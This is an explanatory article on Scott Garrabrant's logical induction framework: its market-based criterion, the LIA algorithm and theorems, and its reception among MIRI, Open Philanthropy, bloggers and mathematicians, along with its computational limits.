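# Reception and limits of Scott Garrabrant's logical induction framework

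## What does logical induction claim to have achieved?

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced AI. He published it in September 2016 with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor. The theory centres on a single condition on how a reasoner's probabilities may change over time. Their paper presents an algorithm that meets this condition and proves many theorems about anything that meets it.

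### The problem

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set out to treat logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. For example, someone may know exactly how a program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, yet be unsure of the answer because they have not had time to do the calculation. They need no further observations to settle it, whereas resolving uncertainty about an unseen coin toss requires someone to look at the coin.

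The ordinary laws of probability do not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts such as the digits of pi. If A implies B, the laws require B to be at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, then every statement implies it in the logician's sense, including 1+1=2, so a reasoner who obeys the laws must be at least as sure of B as of 1+1=2. If B is false, the same reasoning forces its probability down to zero. Either way, the laws forbid a probability of 10%, which is what any sensible person who has not looked up the digit would say. The laws suit only a reasoner with logical omniscience, one that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

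The statistician I. J. Good had seen the difficulty by 1950. Later writers, the philosopher Ian Hacking among them, proposed to enforce the law only once someone has proved that A implies B. That removes the absurdity, but it gives no guidance about the time before the proof, which is precisely when one wants a probability. Mathematicians spend much of their lives in that interval. Garrabrant and colleagues open with the Riemann hypothesis and the twin prime conjecture, and ask how far Yitang Zhang's 2014 bound on the gaps between primes should raise one's confidence in the latter. (Both were open in 2016. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI model Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checked the proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*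 the same month.)

It was unclear what would count as a solution, so researchers listed properties that good reasoning under logical uncertainty ought to have and looked for algorithms that had them. Soares, announcing the result in MIRI's *New paper*, recalls that the institute had separate methods for two of these properties. One kind of method recognised patterns in what is provable, and another settled on the right frequencies for statements that look random, such as claims about far-off digits of pi. The two seemed incompatible. Garrabrant's own *History of the Development of Logical Induction* dates the breakthrough to a walk to work in February 2016, when he noticed that a reasoner who failed at either task would lose money without limit to some gambler. Requiring that no gambler could exploit the reasoner in this way would therefore secure both properties. He and Taylor had the core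 of the proof the same day, and making the theory presentable took another six months.

### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Each day the reasoner posts a new list of prices, and a program called a deductive process adds to a list of proved statements. In the paper's standard example, by day n the program has listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Traders are betting strategies that buy and sell shares at the reasoner's current prices, and the reasoner has to take the other side of every trade.

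Suppose a statement and its negation each cost 40 cents. A trader buys one share of each for 80 cents. Exactly one of the two is true, so the pair is worth a dollar and the trader gains 20 cents either way. The trader doesn't need an opinion about the statement, or even to understand it. If the prices never move, the trader can repeat the purchase every day without risk, and its winnings will grow without limit.

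A reasoner's sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion if no trader computable in polynomial time can earn unbounded profits from the reasoner while risking only a bounded loss. "Polynomial time" means that the time needed to choose the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Any computable sequence of probability assignments that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

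The definition depends on how one values a trader's shares before anyone knows which statements are true. Garrabrant and colleagues value them under every assignment of "true" and "false" that elementary logic still allows, given what the deductive process has listed so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A trader can therefore profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, spending $5. Once "A or B" appears on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in total under every remaining assignment.

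The logical induction criterion descends from the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used to defend the laws of probability. They argued that a bookmaker can make a sure profit from anyone who breaks those laws. But the bookmaker can also do this by knowing a single logical fact that the customer doesn't, so avoiding a sure loss requires logical omniscience. The criterion relaxes this standard in two ways. The bookmaker must find the bets in polynomial time, and a finite profit does not count as exploitation. The second change is larger than it may look, because it means the criterion constrains prices in the long run but not on any particular day. For example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices are set to zero on the 23rd day.

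The amount a trader buys or sells must also vary continuously with the prices, because some sentences refer to their own prices. A rich enough language contains a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and its share is worth a dollar, so traders should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and its share is worthless, so traders should sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the market could not settle on any price. A continuous trader might instead buy a full share below 49 cents, sell a full share above 51, and shift gradually from buying to selling in between. At some price in that range it neither buys nor sells, and the market can settle there. In effect, traders have access to prices only at finite precision. According to the *History*,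 Taylor proposed the continuity requirement.

### How LIA finds its prices

LIA, the algorithm in the 2016 paper, is computable and meets the criterion for any deductive process. The criterion would be of little use if nothing computable could meet it. LIA works in three steps.

First, LIA puts traders on a budget. Given a trader and a limit of b dollars, it scales down each day's trades so that the trader can never lose more than b dollars under any truth assignment still allowed. If the trader would have stayed within the limit, its trades don't change.

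LIA then combines the budgeted traders into one trading firm. It can list all polynomial-time traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping the program when its time is up. The k-th trader joins on day k, with one copy for each whole-number budget b, and each copy's trades are weighted by 2^−(k+b). Since a copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, the copies' total weighted losses cannot exceed $2. So if one trader could exploit the market, its winnings would eventually far exceed the losses of the rest, and the firm would exploit the market too.

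LIA must then find prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. A rule for adjusting prices shows that such prices exist. It raises the price of each statement by the number of shares the firm would buy at the present prices, lowers it by the number the firm would sell, and keeps it between zero and one dollar. Because the firm's strategy is continuous, the rule is too, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot make money. LIA has to write its prices as fractions, so it searches for a close approximation, at which the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n whatever turns out to be true. The firm's total gain over all time is therefore at most a dollar, which means that neither the firm nor any trader in it exploits the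 market.

LIA searches by brute force and was not meant for practical use. MIRI presented it as a counterpart to Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, an ideal and uncomputable method for predicting observations.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the criterion to satisfy only two of their desiderata, that the method be computable and that no efficient bookmaker can exploit it. They prove each of the other properties by contradiction. If the prices lacked the property, some trader could make unlimited profits, which the criterion rules out.

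Prices converge. If the price of a statement kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could make at least 20 cents a share on every swing, forever, by buying below 40 and selling above 60. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they obey all the laws of probability. Every theorem ends at 1, every refutable statement at 0, and every statement undecided by the axioms strictly in between. Coherence in the limit is not much of an achievement by itself, since Abram Demski had published an algorithm with coherent limits in 2012, and a reasoner can bring every theorem to probability 1 just by waiting for the proofs.

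The more striking result is that a logical inductor outpaces deduction. Take a program that is very slow to run but always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and suppose that no general proof of this exists. For each input n, let φₙ be the statement that the output on n is 0, 1 or 2. Each φₙ is quick to write down, though proving it means running the program, which may take until long after day n. The theorem is that

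Pₙ(φₙ) → 1,

where Pₙ is the price on day n. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that some program can write out in polynomial time, however long their proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare G. H. Hardy, who, having verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas, could come to trust the next one before checking it. Logical relations between statements obey a similar theorem. While the output on n is still unknown, the prices of "it is 0", "it is 1" and "it is 2" come to add up to a dollar.

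Where there is no pattern to find, the prices settle on frequencies. Consider the claim that a certain digit of pi is a 7, where the position of the digit grows so fast with n that nobody could compute it by day n. The price on day n tends to 10 cents. This rests on the assumption that the digits really are unpredictable to efficient methods, which the theorem does not itself establish. (Each individual claim still goes to 0 or 1 in the end, once the deductive process catches up.)

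The remaining theorems concern a reasoner's beliefs about itself. A logical inductor comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities, with an error that vanishes over time. Faced each day with a fresh sentence of the type "my price today is below 50 cents", it assigns prices that approach 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell on which side they will fall. It also trusts its future beliefs. Very roughly,

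P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

If a logical inductor is asked how probable φ is, supposing that it will later think φ more than 95% likely, it answers about 95% or higher, even if it now thinks φ improbable. The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly, because a reasoner that knew its later probabilities perfectly could, and should, disagree with its later self about paradoxical sentences. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove that whatever it proves is true, so pure deduction cannot supply this kind of self-trust.

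These results describe either the limit for a single statement or the eventual trend along an infinite sequence, without specifying when that trend begins. They do not give a figure for how much Zhang's bound should have raised confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which is the paper's opening question.

### The long paper and the short one

*Logical Induction* (2016), which runs to over 120 pages with its appendices, appeared on the preprint server arXiv in September 2016. The Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity (ECCC), an online archive for complexity theorists, carries it as report TR16-154, dated 21 September. An abridged version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), followed at the 2017 conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK). It states the criterion and a selection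 of the theorems, and leaves the proofs and the construction of LIA to the long paper.

The TARK paper lists twelve desiderata and claims that LIA meets them all. The long paper makes the same claim about those twelve but adds five more. Number 13 asks that a reasoner become certain of a general law as it sees more and more of its instances confirmed, and no method can satisfy this together with the first two on the list. The long paper leaves numbers 14 to 17 open: efficiency, directing effort towards questions that matter for a decision, sensible answers about logically impossible suppositions, and credit to new theories for explaining old evidence. It states that LIA fails 14 and 15, and calls the case of 16 and 17 "interesting but unclear". It also grants that a reader may dispute how well LIA meets some of the first twelve, since LIA meets certain of them only asymptotically. The TARK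 paper's count of twelve out of twelve is therefore fair, but its list omits the desiderata that LIA fails.

Garrabrant and colleagues claim no more for the result in the TARK version than they did before. In both papers they call it a "partial solution" and say that the criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts. In the TARK version they also concede that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", and that a more principled account of the individual steps may yet be found. The updates are hard to interpret because LIA finds new prices by blind search, without a simple rule like Bayes' theorem for getting from yesterday's price to today's.

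The concluding remarks in the TARK version cover most of what the shorter list omits. The inductor does not use its resources efficiently. It is not a decision-making algorithm, in that it does not choose what to think about. Its good properties hold only in the limit, or asymptotically "with poor convergence bounds". The authors say it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about impossible suppositions or make use of old evidence. The only omitted item the remarks do not mention is the thirteenth desideratum, which no computable and coherent method can meet.

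## Who praised it, who doubted it, and on what grounds?

Garrabrant and colleagues posted the preprint on 12 September 2016, and public reaction began within days. On 14 September, a stock market speculator who writes as Peter discussed it on the *Bayesian Investor Blog*. He thought the result was potentially important and liked its use of prediction markets. He guessed that it would become at least as famous as Judea Pearl's work on causality, which gave scientists a mathematical language for cause and effect. But he was "somewhat skeptical that it will have an important effect on AI safety", which was MIRI's reason for doing the work. He also credited the theory with evading Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which overstates the result, because a logical inductor only assigns probabilities to statements that the axioms leave undecided and doesn't settle them.

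MIRI itself was more positive. In October, MIRI (2016) ran an "Ask MIRI Anything" thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with one's money and career. Taylor, Benson-Tilsen and Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had all co-written the paper and were listed among the likely participants. One MIRI respondent wrote that the framework "feels to me like a large step forward", and valued it as a model of good reasoning with limited computing power and for its theorem about self-trust. The respondent also reported early work on agents that model the world with a logical inductor and in some cases form sensible beliefs about their own actions.

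The same writer wanted a Bayesian reading of the theory, in which each trader would be a hypothesis that gains or loses probability as evidence comes in. Taylor, answering a question about the ideal MIRI researcher, cited the whole project as a model in which researchers started from a vague philosophical problem, turned parts of it into formal desiderata, and eventually satisfied many of them at once. All this is useful evidence of what MIRI thought it had achieved, but weak evidence of the work's quality, since the inventors' own institute wrote it during a fundraising drive.

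### Open Philanthropy's first verdict

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had recently taken up risks from advanced AI as a cause, had by then asked MIRI for five of its best papers or results from 2015 and 2016. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided the four written papers among themselves for review, and Open Philanthropy commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

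The fifth item was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential. No outside reviewer saw it, but Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and wrote reviews. Open Philanthropy published reviews of only three finished papers, so the published criticism is about the work that led up to logical induction.

*Inductive Coherence*, which Garrabrant wrote with Benya Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Soares, is the closest of those papers to logical induction. It presents a method that respects logical relations between statements, one of the two methods that logical induction later united. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the first external reviewer could not see why the properties the method guaranteed were the right ones to want. The algorithm also took time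 doubly exponential in the number of steps. Worse, someone who had to act after a short time would have no idea how far the current estimate was from its final value, and the reviewer suspected that no program could compute this distance in general. A second external reviewer asked for natural examples in which the method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not.

Logical induction partly answers the complaint about arbitrary properties, because its theorems all follow from one requirement, that no efficient trader can exploit the prices. It also has a natural example in the digits of pi. It doesn't help someone who has to act after a short time, because its guarantees still concern the long run and LIA doesn't show how far today's price is from its limit.

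One of Open Philanthropy's own advisers, reviewing the same paper, had a different worry. A reasoner that misses a pattern may still be safe if it is suitably unsure of what it hasn't proved. A reasoner with the paper's guarantee might be certain of something unproved, as long as more computation would lead it to correct the mistake. The adviser therefore thought the guarantee had more to do with a system's strength than with its safety. But the adviser was interested to learn that MIRI had a second notion of good reasoning that it could not reconcile with the first, and "could imagine that panning out". Logical induction later reconciled the two notions.

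In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed that neither of the two forerunner papers was compelling alone, and that the lack of natural examples was a weakness. But he rejected the objection about running time. He wrote that MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms", and that the existing ideals of inductive reasoning were uncomputable, so even a doubly exponential algorithm was progress. He attributed the disagreement over the work's value to two other judgements. Compared with the advisers, he thought it was much harder to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI came first. A reader who rejects both judgements has little reason to fund logical induction as safety research, even if the mathematics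 is good.

Overall, Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, tentatively, that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research the funder might support. It likened the total output under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, so this was not a measure of MIRI's best work over its history. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers.

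Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000 for one year. Its reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. It doubted its own ability to judge such unusual work, wanted more people in the field, credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the problem of giving an AI the right values, and felt it owed something for the staff time the review had taken. MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy expected to remain unsure until it could study a written version.

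### How independent was the praise?

A critic in the Ask MIRI Anything thread thought the review was worse news than MIRI acknowledged. The critic could accept that MIRI's approach was a long shot, since AI risk is an obscure subject and trying a variety of approaches seems wise, but worried more about the quality of the research. The critic saw little evidence that MIRI did good work by the usual signs, such as academic endorsement, collaboration and interest from industry. The critic found the excitement over logical induction promising, but noted that the bloggers expressing it were "people already in MIRI's sphere of influence/former staff", and that an earlier, much-advertised MIRI result in decision theory had come to little.

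MIRI (2016) reported in its October newsletter that Shtetl-Optimized, the blog of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and the n-Category Café, a group blog on mathematics, had discussed the paper. A critic's objection about the bloggers' ties to MIRI was weak in Aaronson's case. Soares replied that he didn't think MIRI had ever worked with Aaronson, though they were on good terms, and the critic apologised for any overstatement. The objection was fair about Qiaochu Yuan, who wrote the n-Category Café post. Soares confirmed that Yuan had done an unpaid internship at MIRI in 2013, had attended three of its early workshops and had occasionally tutored its staff under contract.

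MIRI answered the point about publication by saying that it was submitting the paper to journals. It added that a non-profit institute can do work that is neither profitable in industry nor rewarded in academic careers, so recreating the pressure to publish would make no sense. Soares also explained the poor reviews. MIRI had submitted the two forerunner papers because the conflict between them had led to logical induction, and he had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that he saw only an 8% chance of outside reviewers rating one of them "good" and a 20% chance for the other. He attributed much of the remaining disagreement to the amount of background a reader needs, and blamed himself for explaining it badly.

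The critic was not persuaded, because Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before and Dewey had spent a hundred hours on the agenda. Blaming their doubts on a lack of understanding, the critic wrote, made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". The critic had the stronger argument about the older papers, since Soares himself agreed that they were slight. Neither side could settle the value of logical induction, which few people outside MIRI had yet had time to study. The critic conceded that the problem would probably fix itself if the result caught on.

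The critic had also bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would be no more favourable than the first. The next review came in 2017, with a grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy attributed the increase largely to two changes. It had made other grants in the field and worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. It had also received a "very positive review" of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. It had previously found nobody of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

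The critic paid, and Shulman sent the money to MIRI. But the grant is a weaker endorsement than its size suggests. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer or give the reviewer's reasons, so nobody else can assess them. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". In its view, there was now a more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of turning out extremely valuable, and a funder may reasonably support work that is unlikely to succeed on that basis. The new grant, at $1.25 million a year, was also somewhat below the annual rate Open Philanthropy had turned down in 2016.

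The complaint about publication became somewhat weaker the same year, when the abridged paper appeared at the TARK conference. Garrabrant and colleagues kept revising the full preprint until December 2020.

### The n-Category Café

The fullest early exchange with mathematicians and philosophers took place under Yuan's (2016) blog post, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. Yuan explained the criterion as a weakened ban on sure losses and hoped mathematicians would take an interest. He speculated that the theory might clarify the informal probabilistic arguments mathematicians use for and against hard conjectures. A recent example was Kent Boklan and John Conway's argument that there are no Fermat primes (primes one greater than a power of two, such as 17 and 257) beyond those already known.

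David Corfield, a philosopher who had written about degrees of belief in mathematics, was disappointed. He wanted to know what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture, and he expected little help because LIA cannot direct its effort towards the claims that matter for a decision, a limitation acknowledged in the paper (desideratum 15). He cited the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about which three-dimensional shapes count as spheres. According to the mathematician John Morgan, experts had no consensus about it until William Thurston proposed a much broader conjecture that included it. They then came to believe both, although Thurston's evidence had no direct bearing on Poincaré's claim.

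For Corfield the centre of the matter was analogy. The mathematician George Pólya had proposed that if A is analogous to B, and A turns out to be true, then B becomes more likely. Corfield's example was Leonhard Euler, who treated sin x / x as though it were a polynomial and factorised it by its roots:

sin x / x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

The usual series for the left side begins 1 − x²/6. Matching the x² terms on the two sides gives

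1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6.

Nothing in Euler's day justified treating the function this way. A later theorem of Karl Weierstrass justified it, in terms unavailable to Euler. Corfield wanted to know what about the resemblance made Euler trust it.

The mathematician Mike Shulman asked whether a logical inductor could detect analogies, and Benson-Tilsen replied that in one sense it detects every analogy that an efficient method can detect. For example, φₙ and ψₙ might be sequences of statements about two different kinds of mathematical object. If a program can write both out quickly, the statements are hard to decide, and φₙ and ψₙ are usually true or false together, the inductor's prices for them will draw together, except where a difference between the prices predicts the truth better. Benson-Tilsen added that if human mathematicians have some procedure for making accurate creative leaps,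 then presumably a polynomial-time trader can use it too, and the inductor's prices must become at least as accurate as that trader's predictions.

Shulman found this interesting, "at least philosophically". He doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use could be written as two lists of statements matched one to one, though he accepted that the theory offers some insight into how a reasoner might detect analogies. Benson-Tilsen agreed with that analysis. The exchange doesn't answer Corfield's question, because Euler was working with one function and had no long list of matched cases. The theorem guarantees that an inductor will eventually profit from a dependable kind of analogy, but it doesn't explain why a particular analogy deserves trust the first time. Yuan thought that how people actually use analogy was probably a matter for cognitive science, and that the paper addressed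 how an ideal but limited mathematician ought to reason. That distinction is fair, but Corfield was asking about reasoned belief, which is also part of the paper's subject.

Corfield also showed how one can learn from a purely logical fact. Suppose you have derived a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and are 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is zero the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. You already knew the area of the ring. What you learn is that your formula agrees with it. If you had given a 10% chance to the formula's being wrong and still agreeing, your confidence should rise to

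0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83%.

Standard Bayesian accounts handle such cases poorly because they assume you saw the agreement as soon as you wrote the formula down. Yuan and Shulman both traced the difficulty to this assumption of logical omniscience. Logical induction drops it, but Garrabrant and his coauthors leave open whether the framework then gives the right credit.

The mathematician Terence Tao pointed to another approach without judging logical induction. The computer scientist Boaz Barak had proposed a "Bayesian" kind of complexity theory built on pseudo-distributions, which behave like probability distributions under every sufficiently simple test even if they correspond to no actual distribution. Tao noted that this approach did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, brought up "bounded rationality", which he called a buzzphrase. It refers to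 models of decision-makers that account for the effort that thinking takes. Economists had worked on it for years, and Baez suspected that a theory of probability for mathematical statements would need it too. Soares hoped that logical induction would lead to such a theory, and asked Baez which directions he would like to see. The thread ends with Soares's own list of open problems, including which results of game theory hold for players with limited reasoning power and how a reasoner should choose which computations to run.

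### Later academic work

Andrew MacFie, a mathematician then at Carleton University in Canada who had discussed the subject with Barak, took up the same problem soon afterwards. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) cites Garrabrant and colleagues as the latest in a line of work that combines logic with probability and, he remarks, focuses less on practicality. He does not assess their theorems. He considers only problems that always have a right answer that some program can find, because a bet on a statement that nobody can prove or refute has no defined outcome. Garrabrant and colleagues include such statements and value bets on them by what logic still allows.

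MacFie also judges a method by its average score on problems of a given size, whereas the logical induction criterion concerns a trader's total profit over all time. He too considers a market with computationally limited traders. Suppose the assets are instances of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" makes a given logical formula true, and both the seller who sets the prices and the buyer are limited to polynomial time. He reports that the buyer can then make more than some fixed profit at infinitely many problem sizes, unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). LIA does not face this obstacle, because it may take far longer to set its prices than any single trader takes to choose its trades. The comparison shows how much LIA's guarantee of unexploitability depends on this extra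 time.

Christiano, who had reviewed the unpublished result for Open Philanthropy, later worked on uncertain mathematical estimates from another direction. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a habit of informal reasoning. When people know nothing about how two quantities are related, they estimate the average of the product by multiplying the averages:

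E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y].

For example, one might estimate the chance that both n and n + 2 are prime at about 1/(ln n)², the product of the separate chances, and then revise the estimate after noticing that if n is odd, n + 2 is odd too. Christiano and colleagues propose a "heuristic estimator" as a possible formal account of such reasoning, in which each new argument may change the estimate. Such an account would be directly relevant to the informal arguments that Yuan hoped logical induction might illuminate. It is also closer to Corfield's question, because it starts from the arguments that lead a mathematician to an estimate, whereas logical induction starts from the bets that someone would lose by relying on a bad estimate.

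## Can it be run, and does it tell us anything about real machine learning?

LIA is computable, so in principle someone could program and run it, but it would be hopelessly slow. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" and explain that they chose their definitions to make the theory clear rather than the algorithm fast.

### Why LIA is so slow

LIA spends much of its computation on a brute-force search for each day's prices, trying one list of fractions after another until one works. To check a list, it calculates what the trading firm would buy and sell at those prices, then values those trades under every assignment of "true" and "false" to the statements involved. Thirty statements have 2³⁰ assignments, about a billion, and LIA repeats the check for every candidate list. Even with prices limited to whole cents, thirty statements would have more than 10⁶⁰ possible price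 lists. LIA may need much finer fractions, because the gain it allows the firm halves every day.

A better program could avoid some of this waste by finding the firm's best case one statement at a time, because the check covers all assignments, including inconsistent ones. Keeping traders within their budgets is harder to speed up. LIA has to work out which assignments are still possible given the theorems listed so far, which is a form of the satisfiability problem, and nobody knows a method for solving it that is always fast.

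LIA has no definite running time, because the paper does not specify the order in which LIA lists traders. On day n, LIA runs the first n traders on the list, each with its own polynomial time limit. One version might give the second trader a limit of n² steps, and another might give it n¹⁰⁰. On day 10, those limits are 100 steps and 10¹⁰⁰ steps. The time LIA takes to find prices also depends on the order in which it tries the fractions.

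### A limit on every logical inductor

Even if someone found a much faster algorithm that met the criterion, its users would have no general way of knowing how long to wait for a good answer. To tell them, a program would have to take any statement and any margin of error and name a deadline. If the statement was provable and the margin was 5%, its price would have to stay above 95 cents after that deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.5.1 that no such program can exist for any logical inductor whose axioms are strong enough to describe computations.

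The proof assumes the program exists and uses it to decide whether an arbitrary statement φ is provable. The resulting procedure runs two searches in parallel. One looks for a proof of φ. The other goes through every margin of error and every day, looking for a day after the deadline on which the price of φ is still too low.

If φ is provable, the first search will succeed and the second never will, because the program's deadlines are correct for provable statements. If φ is not provable, its price tends to some limit below a dollar, say 90 cents. The price eventually stays below 95 cents, so the second search will find a missed deadline. Exactly one search finishes in each case, so running both would determine whether φ is provable. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every statement, so the deadline program cannot exist.

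One of Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers had suspected a similar limit in MIRI's earlier method. The proposition rules out a single rule for all statements, but useful deadlines might still exist for narrower classes, such as the results of routine calculations. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor spends computing each day's prices and how many days it needs, but they don't work out what it is.

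A "day" in this theory has no fixed length, which makes statements about speed slippery. A short online post, *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, gives a striking example. Take a logical inductor and keep only its prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the n-th day kept is

2^(2ⁿ).

If we keep only days 2^(2ⁿ) of a logical inductor (days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on) and renumber them 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, doing the same with the deductive process, even exponential-time traders can't exploit the new sequence. If one could, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original inductor by copying its trades on the kept days and doing nothing on the others. The polynomial-time trader would have enough time to do this because 2^(2ⁿ) grows much faster than the exponential-time trader's running time. The restriction to polynomial time therefore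 affects when an inductor learns a pattern more than whether it ever does.

### Could a cheaper version work?

Garrabrant and colleagues defend the theory by pointing to Solomonoff's theory of induction. His ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis about its observations, gives simpler ones more weight at the start, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. Nobody can run it, but its basic idea is common in "ensemble methods", which combine the forecasts of many models and often work well in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues hope logical induction will have similar practical counterparts.

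Logical induction would add traders to an ensemble. Each member of an ordinary ensemble makes its own forecast, whereas a trader is given the combined forecast and only has to find an error in it. Many simple traders, each checking for one kind of error, might together produce forecasts that satisfy many logical constraints.

"Logical Induction" sketches an experiment in a limited domain with a collection of very simple traders, whose running time is constant or grows only in proportion to n. The experiment would look for nearly stable prices by gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that engineers use to train neural networks. In discussing desideratum 14, efficiency, the paper calls it "an empirical question" whether the result would learn to respect logical patterns. This had not been tested when the paper was written.

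A positive result would be interesting, but the theorems would not guarantee it. The proof of each theorem relies on a particular trader that could exploit the market if the theorem failed. The traders that exploit incoherent limiting prices can write out their orders in time proportional to log n, so a market of linear-time traders would include them. The trader in the proof about unpredictable digits of pi uses a check that takes about n² steps, and the one that keeps the price of an undecided statement from falling to zero needs about n³ log n. The published proofs of those two results would therefore not carry over to a linear-time market, though other proofs might. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that such a market would lose some of the desirable properties.

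Approximate prices cause a second difficulty, because LIA's guarantee depends on errors that shrink every day. If gradient descent left a one-cent error every day, a trader might collect that cent forever. A practical version would therefore have to be judged by its performance, as ordinary ensembles are.

### Older methods with the same core

Logical induction differs from Solomonoff's theory most importantly in that it predicts statements connected by logic and its experts are traders. Solomonoff's method is also uncomputable while Garrabrant's is computable, but that difference matters less because it depends on time limits. Putting a time limit on Solomonoff's hypotheses gives a computable version of his theory. Removing the time limits from Garrabrant's traders gives an uncomputable version of logical induction, since the firm could no longer tell which traders' programs would ever finish.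 Even then, the prices would not jump to their final values at once. The criterion forbids only unlimited profits, so a trader with unlimited time could still make some money before the prices adjusted.

LIA's method of setting prices also has a close precedent in "defensive forecasting", which Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proposed in 2005. In a simple example, a gambler notices that it rains more than 30% of the time when a weather forecaster says about 30%, and so bets on rain whenever the forecast is near that figure. The forecaster knows the gambler's strategy and looks for a forecast at which the gambler would not bet at all. If the size of the bet varies continuously with the forecast, such a forecast exists unless the gambler always bets on the same side. In that case the forecaster can safely say 100% if the bets are always on rain, or 0% if they are always against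 it. LIA does the same thing on a larger scale, with the trading firm as the gambler.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a tutorial survey, describes defensive forecasting methods as correcting past mistakes rather than trying to foresee the future. It calls them simple, powerful and underappreciated, and shows that they can achieve many kinds of calibration (events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time). So logical induction's central technique has practical versions. But the survey covers predicting a sequence of outcomes and does not test the harder problem that Garrabrant and colleagues took on. Their market has to price all the sentences of a formal language together, including sentences about its own prices, and some of its bets are never settled.

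Garrabrant and colleagues compare their market to a different precedent, a 2012 learning algorithm by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock that also bets on events. They describe their results as extending that idea to every sentence of a formal language. That reasonably describes what is new, and the results could equally well be described as extending defensive forecasting in the same way.

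### Perfect prices that fail the test

The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor found a result that some readers consider a more serious problem for the criterion. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a reasoner whose prices never change can be exploited, whatever those prices are. A logical inductor's prices approach a coherent limit, but a reasoner that posted those limiting prices every day would fail the criterion because its prices would never change.

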